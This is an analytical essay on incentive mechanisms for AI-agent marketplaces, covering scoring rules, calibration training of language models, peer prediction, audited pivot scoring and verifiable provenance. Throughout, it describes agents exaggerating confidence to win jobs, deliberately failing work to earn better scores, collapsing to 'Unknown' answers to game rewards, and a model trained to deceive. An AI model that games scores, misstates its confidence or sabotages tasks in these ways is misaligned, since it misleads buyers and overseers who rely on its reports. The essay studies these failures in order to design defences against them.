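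A platform needs more than calibration to compare agents. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, its 70% claims come true about 70% of the time. Suppose half of an agent's jobs pass the tests and it says 50% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its claims don't help a buyer judge any particular job. Another agent might sort the same jobs into those with a 90% chance of passing and those with a 10% chance, and report those chances. It is equally well calibrated, but its average Brier penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

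Ranking agents by Brier score rewards informative claims, but it also rewards taking easy jobs. An honest agent that accepts only jobs with a 95% chance of success expects a penalty of about 0.05 per job, while an honest agent that accepts jobs with a 60% chance expects 0.24. To correct for this, the platform could give all agents the same test jobs, or compare each claim with a baseline such as the usual success rate for that kind of job. If the baseline is *b* and an honest agent believes the chance of success is *p*, it expects a penalty (*p* − *b*)² lower than the baseline's. It gains nothing by claiming 95% when the baseline is also 95%, but expects to gain 0.16 by correctly claiming 90% when the baseline is 50%.

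A seller, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the outcome. It can forecast a 0% chance of success, fail on purpose and receive a perfect Brier score. If the baseline forecast were 95%, the seller would beat it by 0.90, far more than it could gain by doing the work. A marketplace therefore has to pay for success as well as for accurate probabilities.

### Training models to state their confidence

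Developers face the same problem when they train a language model to state how likely its answers are to be correct. The usual training gives the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty from that reward. A model that states its true confidence *p* then expects

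*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

which rises with *p*, so the model earns most by giving its best answer and stating its true confidence. With an unbounded penalty such as the log score, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. Calibration was measured by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. The gap was 0.37, or 37 percentage points, after ordinary training and 0.03 when the reward included the Brier term. Accuracy was 63.0% after ordinary training and 62.1% with the Brier term. Asking the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty reduced its gap only from 0.37 to 0.34. In mathematics, the Brier term reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy.

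The model was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions. After training on the paragraphs, its gap on six other benchmarks was 0.21, better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still large. It sometimes gave contradictory answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%. A seller agent that learned to give honest probabilities for debugging might still overstate its chances in a security audit.

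The weight on the Brier term matters too. If it counts double, a model with confidence *p* has an expected reward of 2*p*² − *p*. This is negative when confidence is below 50%, so the model would then do better to answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence and score zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen model learned to do this. The table shows its accuracy on questions similar to those Damani and colleagues used.

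| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model gave up most often on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Double weighting made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A marketplace can apply the same limit to its own payments. If a client pays $8 for success, the platform should charge no more than $8 times the Brier penalty.

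Even the safe version may reduce accuracy slightly. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the larger Qwen3-8B and found that the Brier term lowered its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 57.4% to 56.5%. The largest drop was on a set of competition problems, from 40.0% to 32.8%. Their own method rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, so that learning caution does not interfere with learning to solve problems. It raised average accuracy to 60.8%, with a calibration gap of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for the Brier version and 0.372 for ordinary training.

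A marketplace could not simply copy this method. It penalises the absolute rather than squared difference between the stated confidence and a target, and Tan and colleagues point out that such a penalty is not proper. The method avoids much of the problem by having the model attempt each question eight times and using the share of correct attempts as part of the target. But a buyer usually sees one attempt, and under this penalty an agent that believes it has a 70% chance of being correct would then minimise its expected penalty by saying 100%.

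*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) is another variant, in which the model also states how confident it is in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model receives a penalty for any difference between its confidence in the reasoning and its confidence in the answer. If the answer is wrong, it receives an extra penalty for having trusted its reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics.

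| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration gap, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration gap, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| With the Brier term | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee's method | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

The improvement may come partly from a bias towards understating confidence. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a model that estimated its chances at 70% would score best by stating 58%. This helps correct an overconfident model, but it would make a well-calibrated one understate its chances.

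All these experiments used questions with known answers, and none involved buyers or competing sellers. Nobody has tested whether the improvement lasts once a model has to win customers. It may not, because the sellers in El and Zou's experiment misrepresented products slightly more often after training on customers' choices, and further training of that kind could undo the calibration. Training makes a model able to state honest probabilities, but its principal could still tell it to say 95% every time, so the marketplace also has to give principals a reason to want honest probabilities.

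### When no outcome settles the claim

Some claims never produce a result to score, such as a consultant agent's claim that its advice is sound. The platform could ask several reviewers to judge the claim, but it then has to give them a reason to be honest. One approach, peer prediction, pays each reviewer according to how well its verdict predicts another reviewer's.

Suppose half of all advice is sound and each reviewer independently judges it correctly 80% of the time. Two honest reviewers then agree 68% of the time. When the first reviewer gives a verdict, the platform forecasts a 68% chance that the second will agree, and charges the first reviewer the Brier penalty on that forecast. An honest reviewer expects a penalty of 0.22. A reviewer that reports the opposite of its judgment expects 0.35, because its lie makes the forecast less accurate. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since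 neither reviewer gains by lying if the other is honest.

The method assumes that the platform knows how reviewers' opinions are related, here the 68%, and that the reviewers hold the same view. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) lists this as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that dishonest equilibria often give higher rewards. If both reviewers always say "sound", which they can do without reading the advice, they always agree and the penalty falls to 0.10, less than half the penalty for honest reviewers.

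A platform can discourage reviewers from all giving the same answer. The design in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) pays nothing when the answers look suspiciously uniform, although this could also hurt honest reviewers of a seller whose advice is always sound. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), reviewers can still all give the same answer, but they earn nothing by doing so.

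Other kinds of collusion are harder to prevent. Reviewers could agree to swap the meanings of "sound" and "unsound". Their verdicts would predict each other just as well, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, for a large class of mechanisms designed without information about how opinions are related, honesty can never pay strictly more than every such relabelling. Collusion is even harder to prevent when reviewers compare notes after seeing the advice. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, prove that no payment can then make honesty strictly best. Once a reviewer knows what the others will say, its best-paid answer depends on their verdicts rather than its own opinion.

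Reviewers can also end up all giving the same uninformative answer without colluding. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) models reviewers who see quality on a continuous scale but can report only "high" or "low", and who earn money simply for matching each other. Unless their cutoff between the two is exactly right, each reviewer can earn more by moving it slightly, and the cutoffs keep shifting until everyone gives the same answer. People also do not always respond to the incentive as intended. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) discusses a 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao and colleagues in which participants were truthful more often for a fixed payment than for peer prediction payments. However, the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty could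 be an equilibrium.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, also asks each reviewer to predict what the others will say. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A reviewer who thinks the advice is unsound should take that opinion as evidence that others share it, and therefore expect the others to underestimate how common it is. The method works if reviewers start from the same assumptions and update them correctly. Colluders can agree to answer "sound" while predicting that few people will, which makes their answer look surprisingly popular, although they lose some of the reward for accurate predictions.

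Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer to the same question. The second model's score is the logarithm of the later probability minus the logarithm of the earlier one, so it is higher when the second model's answer helps the expert predict the first's. They used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to deceive, and recovered most of the lost truthfulness with an expert about one-sixtieth of its size. Language models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

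Qiu and colleagues show that when participants share assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. They also prove an approximate version for participants who disagree, if the pool is large and diverse. Sellers and reviewers built on a few popular models may not meet that condition, and copies of one model could coordinate without exchanging messages. The guarantee also depends on the expert adjusting to what participants actually do. In the example above, an expert that still expected honest reviewers would score colluders who always said "sound" at 0.31 and honest reviewers at 0.07.

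Another approach corrects overconfident claims instead of paying for honest ones. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a capable but overconfident model with a weaker, better-calibrated one. In its example, the weaker model always gives an investment a 50% chance of doubling, while the stronger one gives 10% in half the cases and 70% in the rest, an average of 40%. Because these averages differ, the two models cannot both be calibrated. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction raises the stronger model's estimates to 20% and 80%, which lowers its average Brier penalty by 0.01 if the weaker model is calibrated. On multiple-choice tests with three families of models, the method reduced the calibration gap by more than 40%.

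The correction depends on the weaker model being calibrated, or nearly so. If only 40% of the investments doubled, the same correction would increase the average penalty by 0.01. A seller that controlled both models could make the weaker one output 70% every time, and the method would then push the seller's claims up. The correction also gives sellers no reason to be honest, since a seller that knows the formula can adjust its claims in advance.

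### Scoring written claims and data

Sellers mostly describe their goods in words, and a platform could ask a language model to grade the description. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, warn that such a grader may give higher scores to fabricated comments. Their alternative, which they tested on students' reviews of each other's homework, turns text into separate points and scores each point with a proper rule:

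1. A language model reads trusted reviews by the instructor and lists the points they make, such as whether a proof's first step is correct.
2. For each point, a language model decides whether the student's review agrees, disagrees or does not mention it.
3. A scoring rule compares each answer with the instructor's review of the same homework. Silence counts as stating the average for the class.
4. The final score is a weighted average, with the rules and weights chosen to match the instructor's own grades as closely as possible.

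Under one of the simpler scoring rules, a reviewer doesn't benefit from bluffing. Suppose the question is whether a program has a security hole, and 20% of programs have one. A reviewer who says nothing scores 0.5.

| Reviewer says | There is a hole | There is no hole |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a hole" | 1 | 0.375 |
| "There is no hole" | 0 | 0.625 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reviewer that has not looked has an expected score of 0.5 whatever it reports, while one that always finds the truth has an expected score of 0.7. Bluffing does not change the first reviewer's expected score, so this rule is proper but not strictly proper.

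Lu and colleagues assume that a reviewer either knows the answer or knows no more than the average, so their scoring doesn't allow for answers like "probably safe". The method also needs a trusted review for comparison. In a marketplace, an auditor could write one for each sale in a random sample, but a seller that bribed the auditor or learned what the review contained could write a description to match it.

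Data sellers could face a similar hidden test. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) values a dataset by how much it raises the log score of a statistical model's predictions on a validation set hidden from the sellers. Adding noise makes the predictions worse, and duplicating records makes them overconfident, so a seller expects the highest value from submitting its true data. This holds only if the sellers agree on the statistical model and the validation set stays secret. A seller that had seen the validation set could remove records that did not fit it. Sim and colleagues also assume that each seller submits one dataset under one identity, which a Sybil attack would violate.

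## Why scored agents still exaggerate when the report wins the job

A strictly proper score makes honesty a seller's best choice only if the seller earns nothing else from its report. In a marketplace, the stated probability often also decides who gets the job. Suppose a buyer hires only a seller that states at least an 80% chance of success, and the job is worth $4 to the seller. A seller that believes its chance is 70% loses the job by telling the truth. If it says 80%, it gets the job, and its expected Brier penalty rises by (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01. If the platform charges $8 times the Brier penalty, the exaggeration costs the seller 8 cents. Exaggerating remains profitable unless the platform charges at least $400 times the penalty.

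Call that multiplier the Brier weight. A seller whose belief is a distance *d* below the cutoff gains from exaggerating whenever

prize > weight × *d*²

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this threshold manipulation and proves that no weight, however large, stops it completely. A seller gets the whole prize as soon as its report reaches the cutoff, but a small exaggeration costs almost nothing, so a seller close enough to the cutoff gains by exaggerating. With a weight of $8, even a seller that believes its chance is 10% should claim 80%, because the claim costs $3.92, less than the prize. With a weight of $400, only sellers within 10 points of the cutoff gain, and narrowing that range to 5 points takes a weight of $1,600.

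Exaggerating past the 80% cutoff would increase an agent's penalty without winning it anything more. Exaggerated claims should therefore cluster at exactly 80%, and the platform can look for that cluster.

Heavy weights can make penalties far larger than earnings and give sellers a reason to sabotage jobs. With a weight of $400, a seller that states an 80% chance of success pays $16 if it succeeds and $256 if it fails, on a job that earns it $4. The weight is also 50 times the $8 limit from the previous section, so an honest seller could do better by stating 0% and sabotaging the job. With a 70% chance of success, for example, its expected penalty for honesty is $84. Such weights are safe only if the seller hands over the finished work before it states its confidence, as a coding agent could with a program the buyer hasn't tested yet.

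### Older results on forecasts that lead to decisions

A forecaster may also misreport even if it doesn't care what the buyer decides. Suppose a buyer asks a consultant about two vendors, hires the one more likely to succeed, and scores the consultant only on that vendor, since nobody learns how the other would have done. The consultant believes that vendor A has a 60% chance of success and vendor B a 10% chance. If it reports these beliefs, the buyer hires A, and the consultant's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it instead reports 5% for A and an honest 10% for B, the buyer hires B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The consultant therefore steers the buyer to the worse vendor because that vendor's result is easier to predict.

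Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no strictly proper rule exists for a buyer that simply follows the forecasts. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) explains how Chen and colleagues got around this in 2014. The buyer must give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the score by the chance of the option it chose. If it hires the favored vendor nine times in ten, it multiplies the penalty by 10/9 when it hires that vendor and by 10 when it hires the other. The consultant's expected penalty is then the sum of its penalties for both vendors, whichever one it recommends. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that Wang and Pfeiffer later extended the method to markets where forecasters trade assets instead of stating probabilities.

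This method requires the buyer to knowingly hire the worse vendor one time in ten. It also doesn't help with a seller that wants the job for itself, because the seller can still raise its chance of being hired from 10% to 90% by exaggerating.

A prize for the best forecaster is another reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first gets the better score only if the event does not happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it claims 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks is 80% likely. A marketplace creates the same incentive if it gives a badge to the seller with the best Brier score, or if buyers treat the scores as a reputation.

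People do play such contests strategically. In 2017, the data-science site Kaggle held a contest to predict college basketball games. The winner modelled the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't be strictly best in any contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule without chance. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some misstatements make no difference. They propose a lottery in which a better score buys better odds. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

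(1 + own score − rival's score)/2

where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. A forecaster cannot change its rival's score, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its own expected score. The disadvantage is that luck decides most of a single round. If the two forecasters above are honest and the event happens, their chances of winning are 48.5% and 51.5%. A platform can hold a separate lottery for each of many unrelated events and give the prize to whoever wins the most, and the best forecaster then becomes almost certain to win. This suits a badge for past forecasts. It can't decide who gets the next job on the strength of a forecast about that job, because the lottery needs the result first.

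### Raising the cutoff

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) accepts that sellers will exaggerate and moves the cutoff to allow for it. Suppose the Brier weight is $400 and the buyer needs an 80% chance of success. Overstating by *d* costs the seller 400*d*² dollars, which reaches the $4 prize at *d* = 0.1. Sellers will therefore exaggerate by up to 10 points, so the buyer can set the cutoff at 90%.

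| Seller believes | Cost of claiming 90% | Seller states | Buyer hires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $9.00 | 75% | No |
| 79% | $4.84 | 79% | No |
| 80% | $4.00 | 80% or 90%, with equal profit | Only if it says 90% |
| 85% | $1.00 | 90% | Yes |
| 95% | No need to claim it | 95% | Yes |

Apart from the seller at exactly 80%, the buyer hires the same sellers as it would if it could read their beliefs. With the Brier score, the right cutoff is

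requirement + √(prize/weight)

The buyer doesn't need to know how common good and bad sellers are. Other strictly proper scores also work, but their cutoffs differ. With a requirement of 60% and a prize worth 4% of the weight, the cutoff is 80% under the Brier score and 73% under the log score.

The cutoff can also be gradual, as long as it is steep enough. In the example, the buyer could hire nobody who states 85% or less, everybody who states at least 90%, and a steadily rising share of those in between. If the share rose more slowly, some sellers just above the true requirement would do better to state less than 90% and risk rejection.

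No seller can claim more than 100%, so the weight has to be at least $100 in this example. At a weight of $25, a seller that believes 60% would be willing to claim 100%. The buyer could instead keep the $25 weight and hire only a quarter of the sellers that claim 100%, chosen at random. That cuts the average prize to $1, which is again too little to make sellers that believe less than 80% claim 100%, but it also turns away three-quarters of the good sellers.

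Even when the cutoff works, the stated numbers are wrong. Sellers that say 90% may believe anything from 80% to 90%. A buyer that only accepts or rejects each seller can tolerate these errors, but an insurer that sets premiums from the stated probabilities cannot.

The method also needs the buyer to set a cutoff in advance. If several sellers compete for one job and the buyer picks the highest claim, each seller's cutoff is the highest claim among its rivals. When one seller exaggerates, the others have a reason to exaggerate more.

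### Cancelling the prize

A platform can instead remove the reason to exaggerate. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who asks a forecaster about rain before choosing between the park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants the mayor to choose the hall. The mayor pays the forecaster a proper score, minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The deduction cancels the gain, so only the score influences the forecast.

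In the marketplace example, the platform would charge the hired seller $4. The seller would then gain nothing by exaggerating, so any positive weight on the Brier score would make honesty best. The forecaster doesn't have to know in advance how the buyer will decide, as long as it can check the decision afterwards.

However, the seller's income now has to come from its score, and the platform has to pay losing bidders too. If it pays every bidder $8 × (1 − Brier penalty), an honest bidder with a 70% chance earns $6.32 on average, so ten such bidders would cost the platform over $63 per job. Lowering the $8 to 50 cents reduces the total to about $4. But a 10-point misstatement then costs the seller only half a cent on average, which may not be enough to make it careful.

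The platform also has to know what the job is worth to the seller. At a weight of $8, if it charges $3.90 for a job worth $4, the remaining 10 cents makes exaggeration profitable for sellers up to 11 points below the cutoff. If it charges $4.10, some sellers just above the cutoff will understate their chances to avoid the job. Boutilier derives limits on how far an expert will misreport when the decision maker knows the expert's interests only roughly. The decision maker can tighten these limits by making the score more sensitive near the cutoff, where a misstatement changes the decision, and less sensitive elsewhere.

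### Charging the winner for displacing its rivals

Zhou and colleagues add two terms to Boutilier's payment in a mechanism called audited pivot scoring. Suppose two sellers compete for one job, success is worth $10 to the buyer, the Brier weight is $8, and the rival seller has stated 80%. A seller that outbids the rival receives or pays the following, on top of its $4 profit from the job.

| Term | Amount | What it does |
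|---|---|---|
| Compensation | −$4 | Cancels the profit from winning |
| Pivot charge | −$8 | Takes away what the buyer expected from the displaced rival (80% of $10) |
| Credit for success | +$10 if the job succeeds | Gives the seller a stake in the result |
| Brier payment | $8 × (1 − Brier penalty) | Makes the exact belief the best report |

Suppose the seller believes 70% but claims 81% to win. It expects a $7 credit and pays an $8 pivot charge, so it expects to lose $1, plus about 10 cents from a lower Brier payment. A seller that believes 90% expects a $9 credit and gains $1 by winning. A seller therefore profits from displacing its rival only if it is the better choice. It cannot reduce the pivot charge through its own report, because the charge depends only on the others' reports. Economists have used charges of this kind since the early 1970s.

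The Brier payment is still necessary because, without it, the seller that believes 90% could state anything above 80% and earn the same. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a seller with a belief of 16.5% would have done equally well by reporting anything from 1% to 36%.

Checking every result would be expensive, so the platform audits sellers at random, including those that lost. It pays the last two terms only after an audit and divides them by the audit probability. At an audit rate of 30%, a success brings a credit of $33.33 three times in ten, which is $10 on average. The audit rate must not depend on what the seller reports, or the seller could change its chance of an audit by changing its claim.

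When the prize is known exactly, compensation and a Brier payment already make honesty best. The extra terms help when there is a small error. Suppose again that the platform undercharges for the prize by 10 cents. Under compensation alone, exaggeration pays for a seller up to 11 points short. With the pivot charge, displacing a rival that is one point better costs the seller 10 cents, so exaggeration pays only for a seller within about one point of the rival.

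### How language models responded

Zhou and colleagues tested these incentives on 200 web-search queries. Six agents answered each query, two each on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the platform selected the two with the highest stated confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's answer and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence again under different payment rules. In some conditions, the agent could also consult a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report but didn't point out the best one.

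| What the agent would earn | Payoff tool | Average rise in confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payoff mentioned | No | 0 | 0% |
| Prize for selection | No | 21.8 points | 95.8% |
| Prize and Brier score | No | 7.0 points | 51.6% |
| Prize and Brier score | Yes | – | 75.3% |
| Brier score, with the prize cancelled | Yes | – | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | – | 0.8% |

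The rises are measured against the no-payoff baseline, because asking again also changed the answers. In these tests the prize was as large as the Brier weight, so by the condition above, any exaggeration that reached the cutoff was profitable. About half of the agents without the tool passed up that profit. More of them took it once they could see the payoffs, which suggests that weak calculation had kept some of them honest. A platform shouldn't rely on that weakness as models improve.

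In the tool-assisted tests, the simpler rule of cancelling the prize through compensation alone did better than audited pivot scoring. The platform selected the same agents as it would have from honest reports in 92.5% of queries, against 85.5% under audited pivot scoring. Audited pivot scoring did better when Zhou and colleagues had a program choose the reports and added random errors to its calculations, reducing wrong selections from 18.6% to 11.2%. Both rules did poorly when the platform misjudged the prize by just 5%. Audited pivot scoring then produced the honest selection 46.5% of the time, and compensation alone did so only about 15% of the time. Nobody tested either rule on agents without the payoff tool, so it is unclear whether a model would respond properly to a written description of the payments.

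Better calibration did not remove the incentive to exaggerate. After the agents discussed and revised their estimates, their average Brier penalty fell from 0.414 to 0.198. But when a program then chose the most profitable reports under the prize and Brier score, the selection matched the one honest reports would have produced in only 2.5% of queries.

Exaggeration also made the selected work worse. In another test, six specialist agents looked for the causes of 50 database faults, and the platform forwarded the findings of two. A program again chose the reports, and the diagnosis met the benchmark's standard 62.7% of the time under the prize and Brier score, compared with 90.7% under audited pivot scoring.

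### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Lovén and colleagues prove that if an agent's most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the approval cutoff, the agent can't always choose that action, state its true confidence and act without a person's approval. In a marketplace with such a cutoff, a seller whose best work sometimes has too low a chance of success can't offer its best work on every job, be honest about its chances and win every job. This is nearly true by definition, since an honest seller below the cutoff doesn't get hired.

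A seller can achieve any two of three goals: doing its best work, reporting honestly and winning every job. If it offers its best work, it can report honestly and lose some jobs, or exaggerate and win them all. It can also be honest and win every job by offering something safer and less valuable, such as a small repair to a program instead of a redesign.

A buyer can still choose the right sellers despite the theorem. The same paper derives the raised cutoff for the Brier score, which sorts sellers perfectly even though some of them exaggerate. The theorem also leaves open the possibility of honest reports under other payments. The paper separately proves that honesty stops being best for some sellers whenever the chance of being hired depends on the report, but this result assumes that the platform cannot cancel the prize.

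The theorem also requires honesty about each job, a stricter condition than calibration. If half of a seller's jobs have a 70% chance of success and half have a 90% chance, the seller can say 80% every time, stay perfectly calibrated and win every job at an 80% cutoff. An auditor who compared the seller's claims with its success rate would find nothing wrong.

Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate agent state the probability and paying that agent only for accuracy. For example, a marketplace could hire an independent forecaster to inspect the seller's work. The forecaster would need to know as much about the job as the seller does. If the seller chose and paid the forecaster, the forecaster would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat.

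They also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. The model wrote up to 32 answers to each task, and a formula picked one by subtracting the Brier penalty and adding a bonus if the answer's confidence passed a cutoff. The 540 configurations combined six answer counts, six bonus sizes, three cutoffs and five random seeds. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, because its stated confidence was useless. In an earlier run, the model stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers and 95% in the rest.

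With 32 answers to choose from, a bonus four times the Brier weight raised the average Brier penalty by 41% compared with no bonus. On tasks where the model's usual success rate was below a 70% cutoff, 65.8% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, up from 18.6% without selection. The theory predicts this bunching just above the cutoff. Selection alone did not cause the increase in the penalty, because picking from 32 answers with no bonus halved it. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

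The exaggeration came from the formula, though, not from a decision by the model. The formula rewarded answers above the cutoff and so picked more of them, which means the experiment mainly confirms that the model's answers varied enough for this to matter. The closest marketplace equivalent is a principal that tries many versions of an agent and keeps the most profitable one. That agent would overstate its chances even if nobody had told it to.

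### Where the assumptions break down

All three remedies need a good estimate of the prize, which may be much larger than the profit on one job. If a first job leads to steady work that earns $4 a job, winning is worth $40 at a discount factor of 0.9. With a $400 weight, sellers would exaggerate by up to 32 points, and the raised cutoff of 90% would let in any seller whose honest estimate was at least 58%. Sellers also differ in their costs and prospects, so one cutoff or one charge won't suit them all. The platform could ask each seller what the job is worth to it, but a seller that expected to pay that amount back would understate it.

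The analysis also treats each job separately. Over time, a platform can compare a seller's claims with its results, but small exaggerations take many jobs to detect. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 600 jobs are enough to distinguish a seller that claims an 80% success rate but succeeds 70% of the time from an honest one, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. About 2,400 jobs are enough for a 5-point exaggeration.

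Rare audits make payments very uneven, which matters to risk-averse sellers. When Zhou and colleagues audited a tenth of the results, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web-search test and 30 times in the database test. In more than half of the rounds, the platform audited nobody. With a $400 weight and a 10% audit rate, a seller that claimed an 80% chance of success on a $4 job and failed would owe $2,560 if audited, and few sellers would leave a deposit that large for such a small job.

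Rivals can also collude to lower the pivot charge. Suppose one seller believes 90%, its only rival believes 80%, and the rival agrees to say 50%. The winner's charge falls from $8 to $5, while the rival's Brier payment falls by only 72 cents, so they have $2.28 to share. A principal that runs both sellers needs no agreement. Zhou and colleagues leave collusion for future work, along with whether the charges would cover the platform's payouts.

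Scoring the sellers that lost may be the hardest requirement. A platform can test ten finished programs and use only one, but it can't find out how reliable an unused data feed would have been. It could sometimes hire a losing seller at random, as Chen and colleagues' method requires, but some buyers would then get worse service.

If only the hired seller's result is observable, a simple deposit may be enough. Suppose the seller loses $20 if the job fails. With a $4 profit and a chance of success *p*, it expects 4 − 20(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. A seller that believes its chance is 70% would lose $2 on average, so it should decline the job, and it never has to state a probability. The buyer still needs to know the seller's profit, since a seller that earned $6 would accept at anything above 70%. The buyer also can't use the deposit to tell which of two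 willing sellers is better. And a seller just above 80% expects almost no profit, so honest sellers would probably want a higher price.

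## What verifiable provenance can prove about a claim

Suppose a seller agent offers a language model that finds bugs in programs, and claims that the model scored 92% on a particular test. The test has already happened, so a buyer can ask for a record of it instead of a probability. Several tools make such records hard to fake, but each provides only part of what the buyer wants to know.

| Buyer's question | Tools | What can still be wrong |
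|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim? | Digital signatures, credentials | The signer lied |
| Has anyone changed the record? | Tamper-evident logs, content credentials | The original record was false |
| Did this model get this score? | Secure hardware, proofs of inference | The test was easy, or the seller chose its best run |
| Is that model answering me? | The same tools, applied to each reply | The model is bad at the buyer's kind of work |

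### Who signed the claim

To sign a record, a program computes the record's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the hash with a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Each step takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer, so a platform can check every signature it receives.

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this record. It does not prove that the record is true, since a vendor whose model scored 71% can still sign a claim of 92%. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts as evidence because they come from the party whose cheating the buyer wants to detect. A signature is more useful after someone exposes the lie, because the vendor cannot deny having made the claim and the platform knows whose deposit to take.

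A signature from an independent test laboratory is better evidence if the buyer knows that the signing key belongs to a competent laboratory. A verifiable credential can show this. It is a statement, signed by an issuer such as an accreditation body, that the holder of a particular key has a given status until a set date. The buyer's software checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and whether the issuer has revoked the credential. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, adopted version 2.0 of its format for these credentials in May 2025.

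A lax issuer can make all of this worthless, much as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. Platforms can publish a list of the issuers they accept, recheck some of those issuers' decisions and remove any issuer that certifies anyone who pays.

Owners can also lose a credential to theft or rent it out. Suppose an established seller expects $36 of future profit from its credential, and a stranger who would gain $5 from a lie offers to rent it. If exposure leads to revocation and ends the owner's trade, a rental can benefit both of them when the chance of exposure is below about 14% (5/36). If the issuer never revokes credentials, the owner risks nothing. Short expiry dates limit the damage from theft because a stolen credential soon stops working.

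An agent can also change owners while its key stays the same. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, imagines a supplier buying the purchasing agent that one of its customers relies on. The supplier keeps the agent's name and software but nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine's company, GoDaddy, contributed to the Agent Name Service, a standard meant to let businesses check who operates an agent and whether its owner or software has changed. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, permitted tasks and authority to spend money.

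Sellers need some of the same assurances about buyers. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) calls for proof that a person approved what an agent may do, with limits that the person can withdraw. It cites payment frameworks from Google and Mastercard. These frameworks can show that a purchase was authorised, but not that the product matches its description.

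### Whether anyone changed the record

A seller could sign a score of 84% today and replace it with 92% next month. A tamper-evident log exposes such changes. The log's software hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that a log of a million records contains the score, the operator supplies 20 hashes (640 bytes), which the buyer's software uses to recompute the root.

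Browsers such as Chrome and Safari already use public logs of this kind to catch improperly issued website certificates. A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to the buyer and another to everyone else, so independent witnesses have to compare the roots they receive. The log can also show when each record arrived, which helps against sellers that hide bad results.

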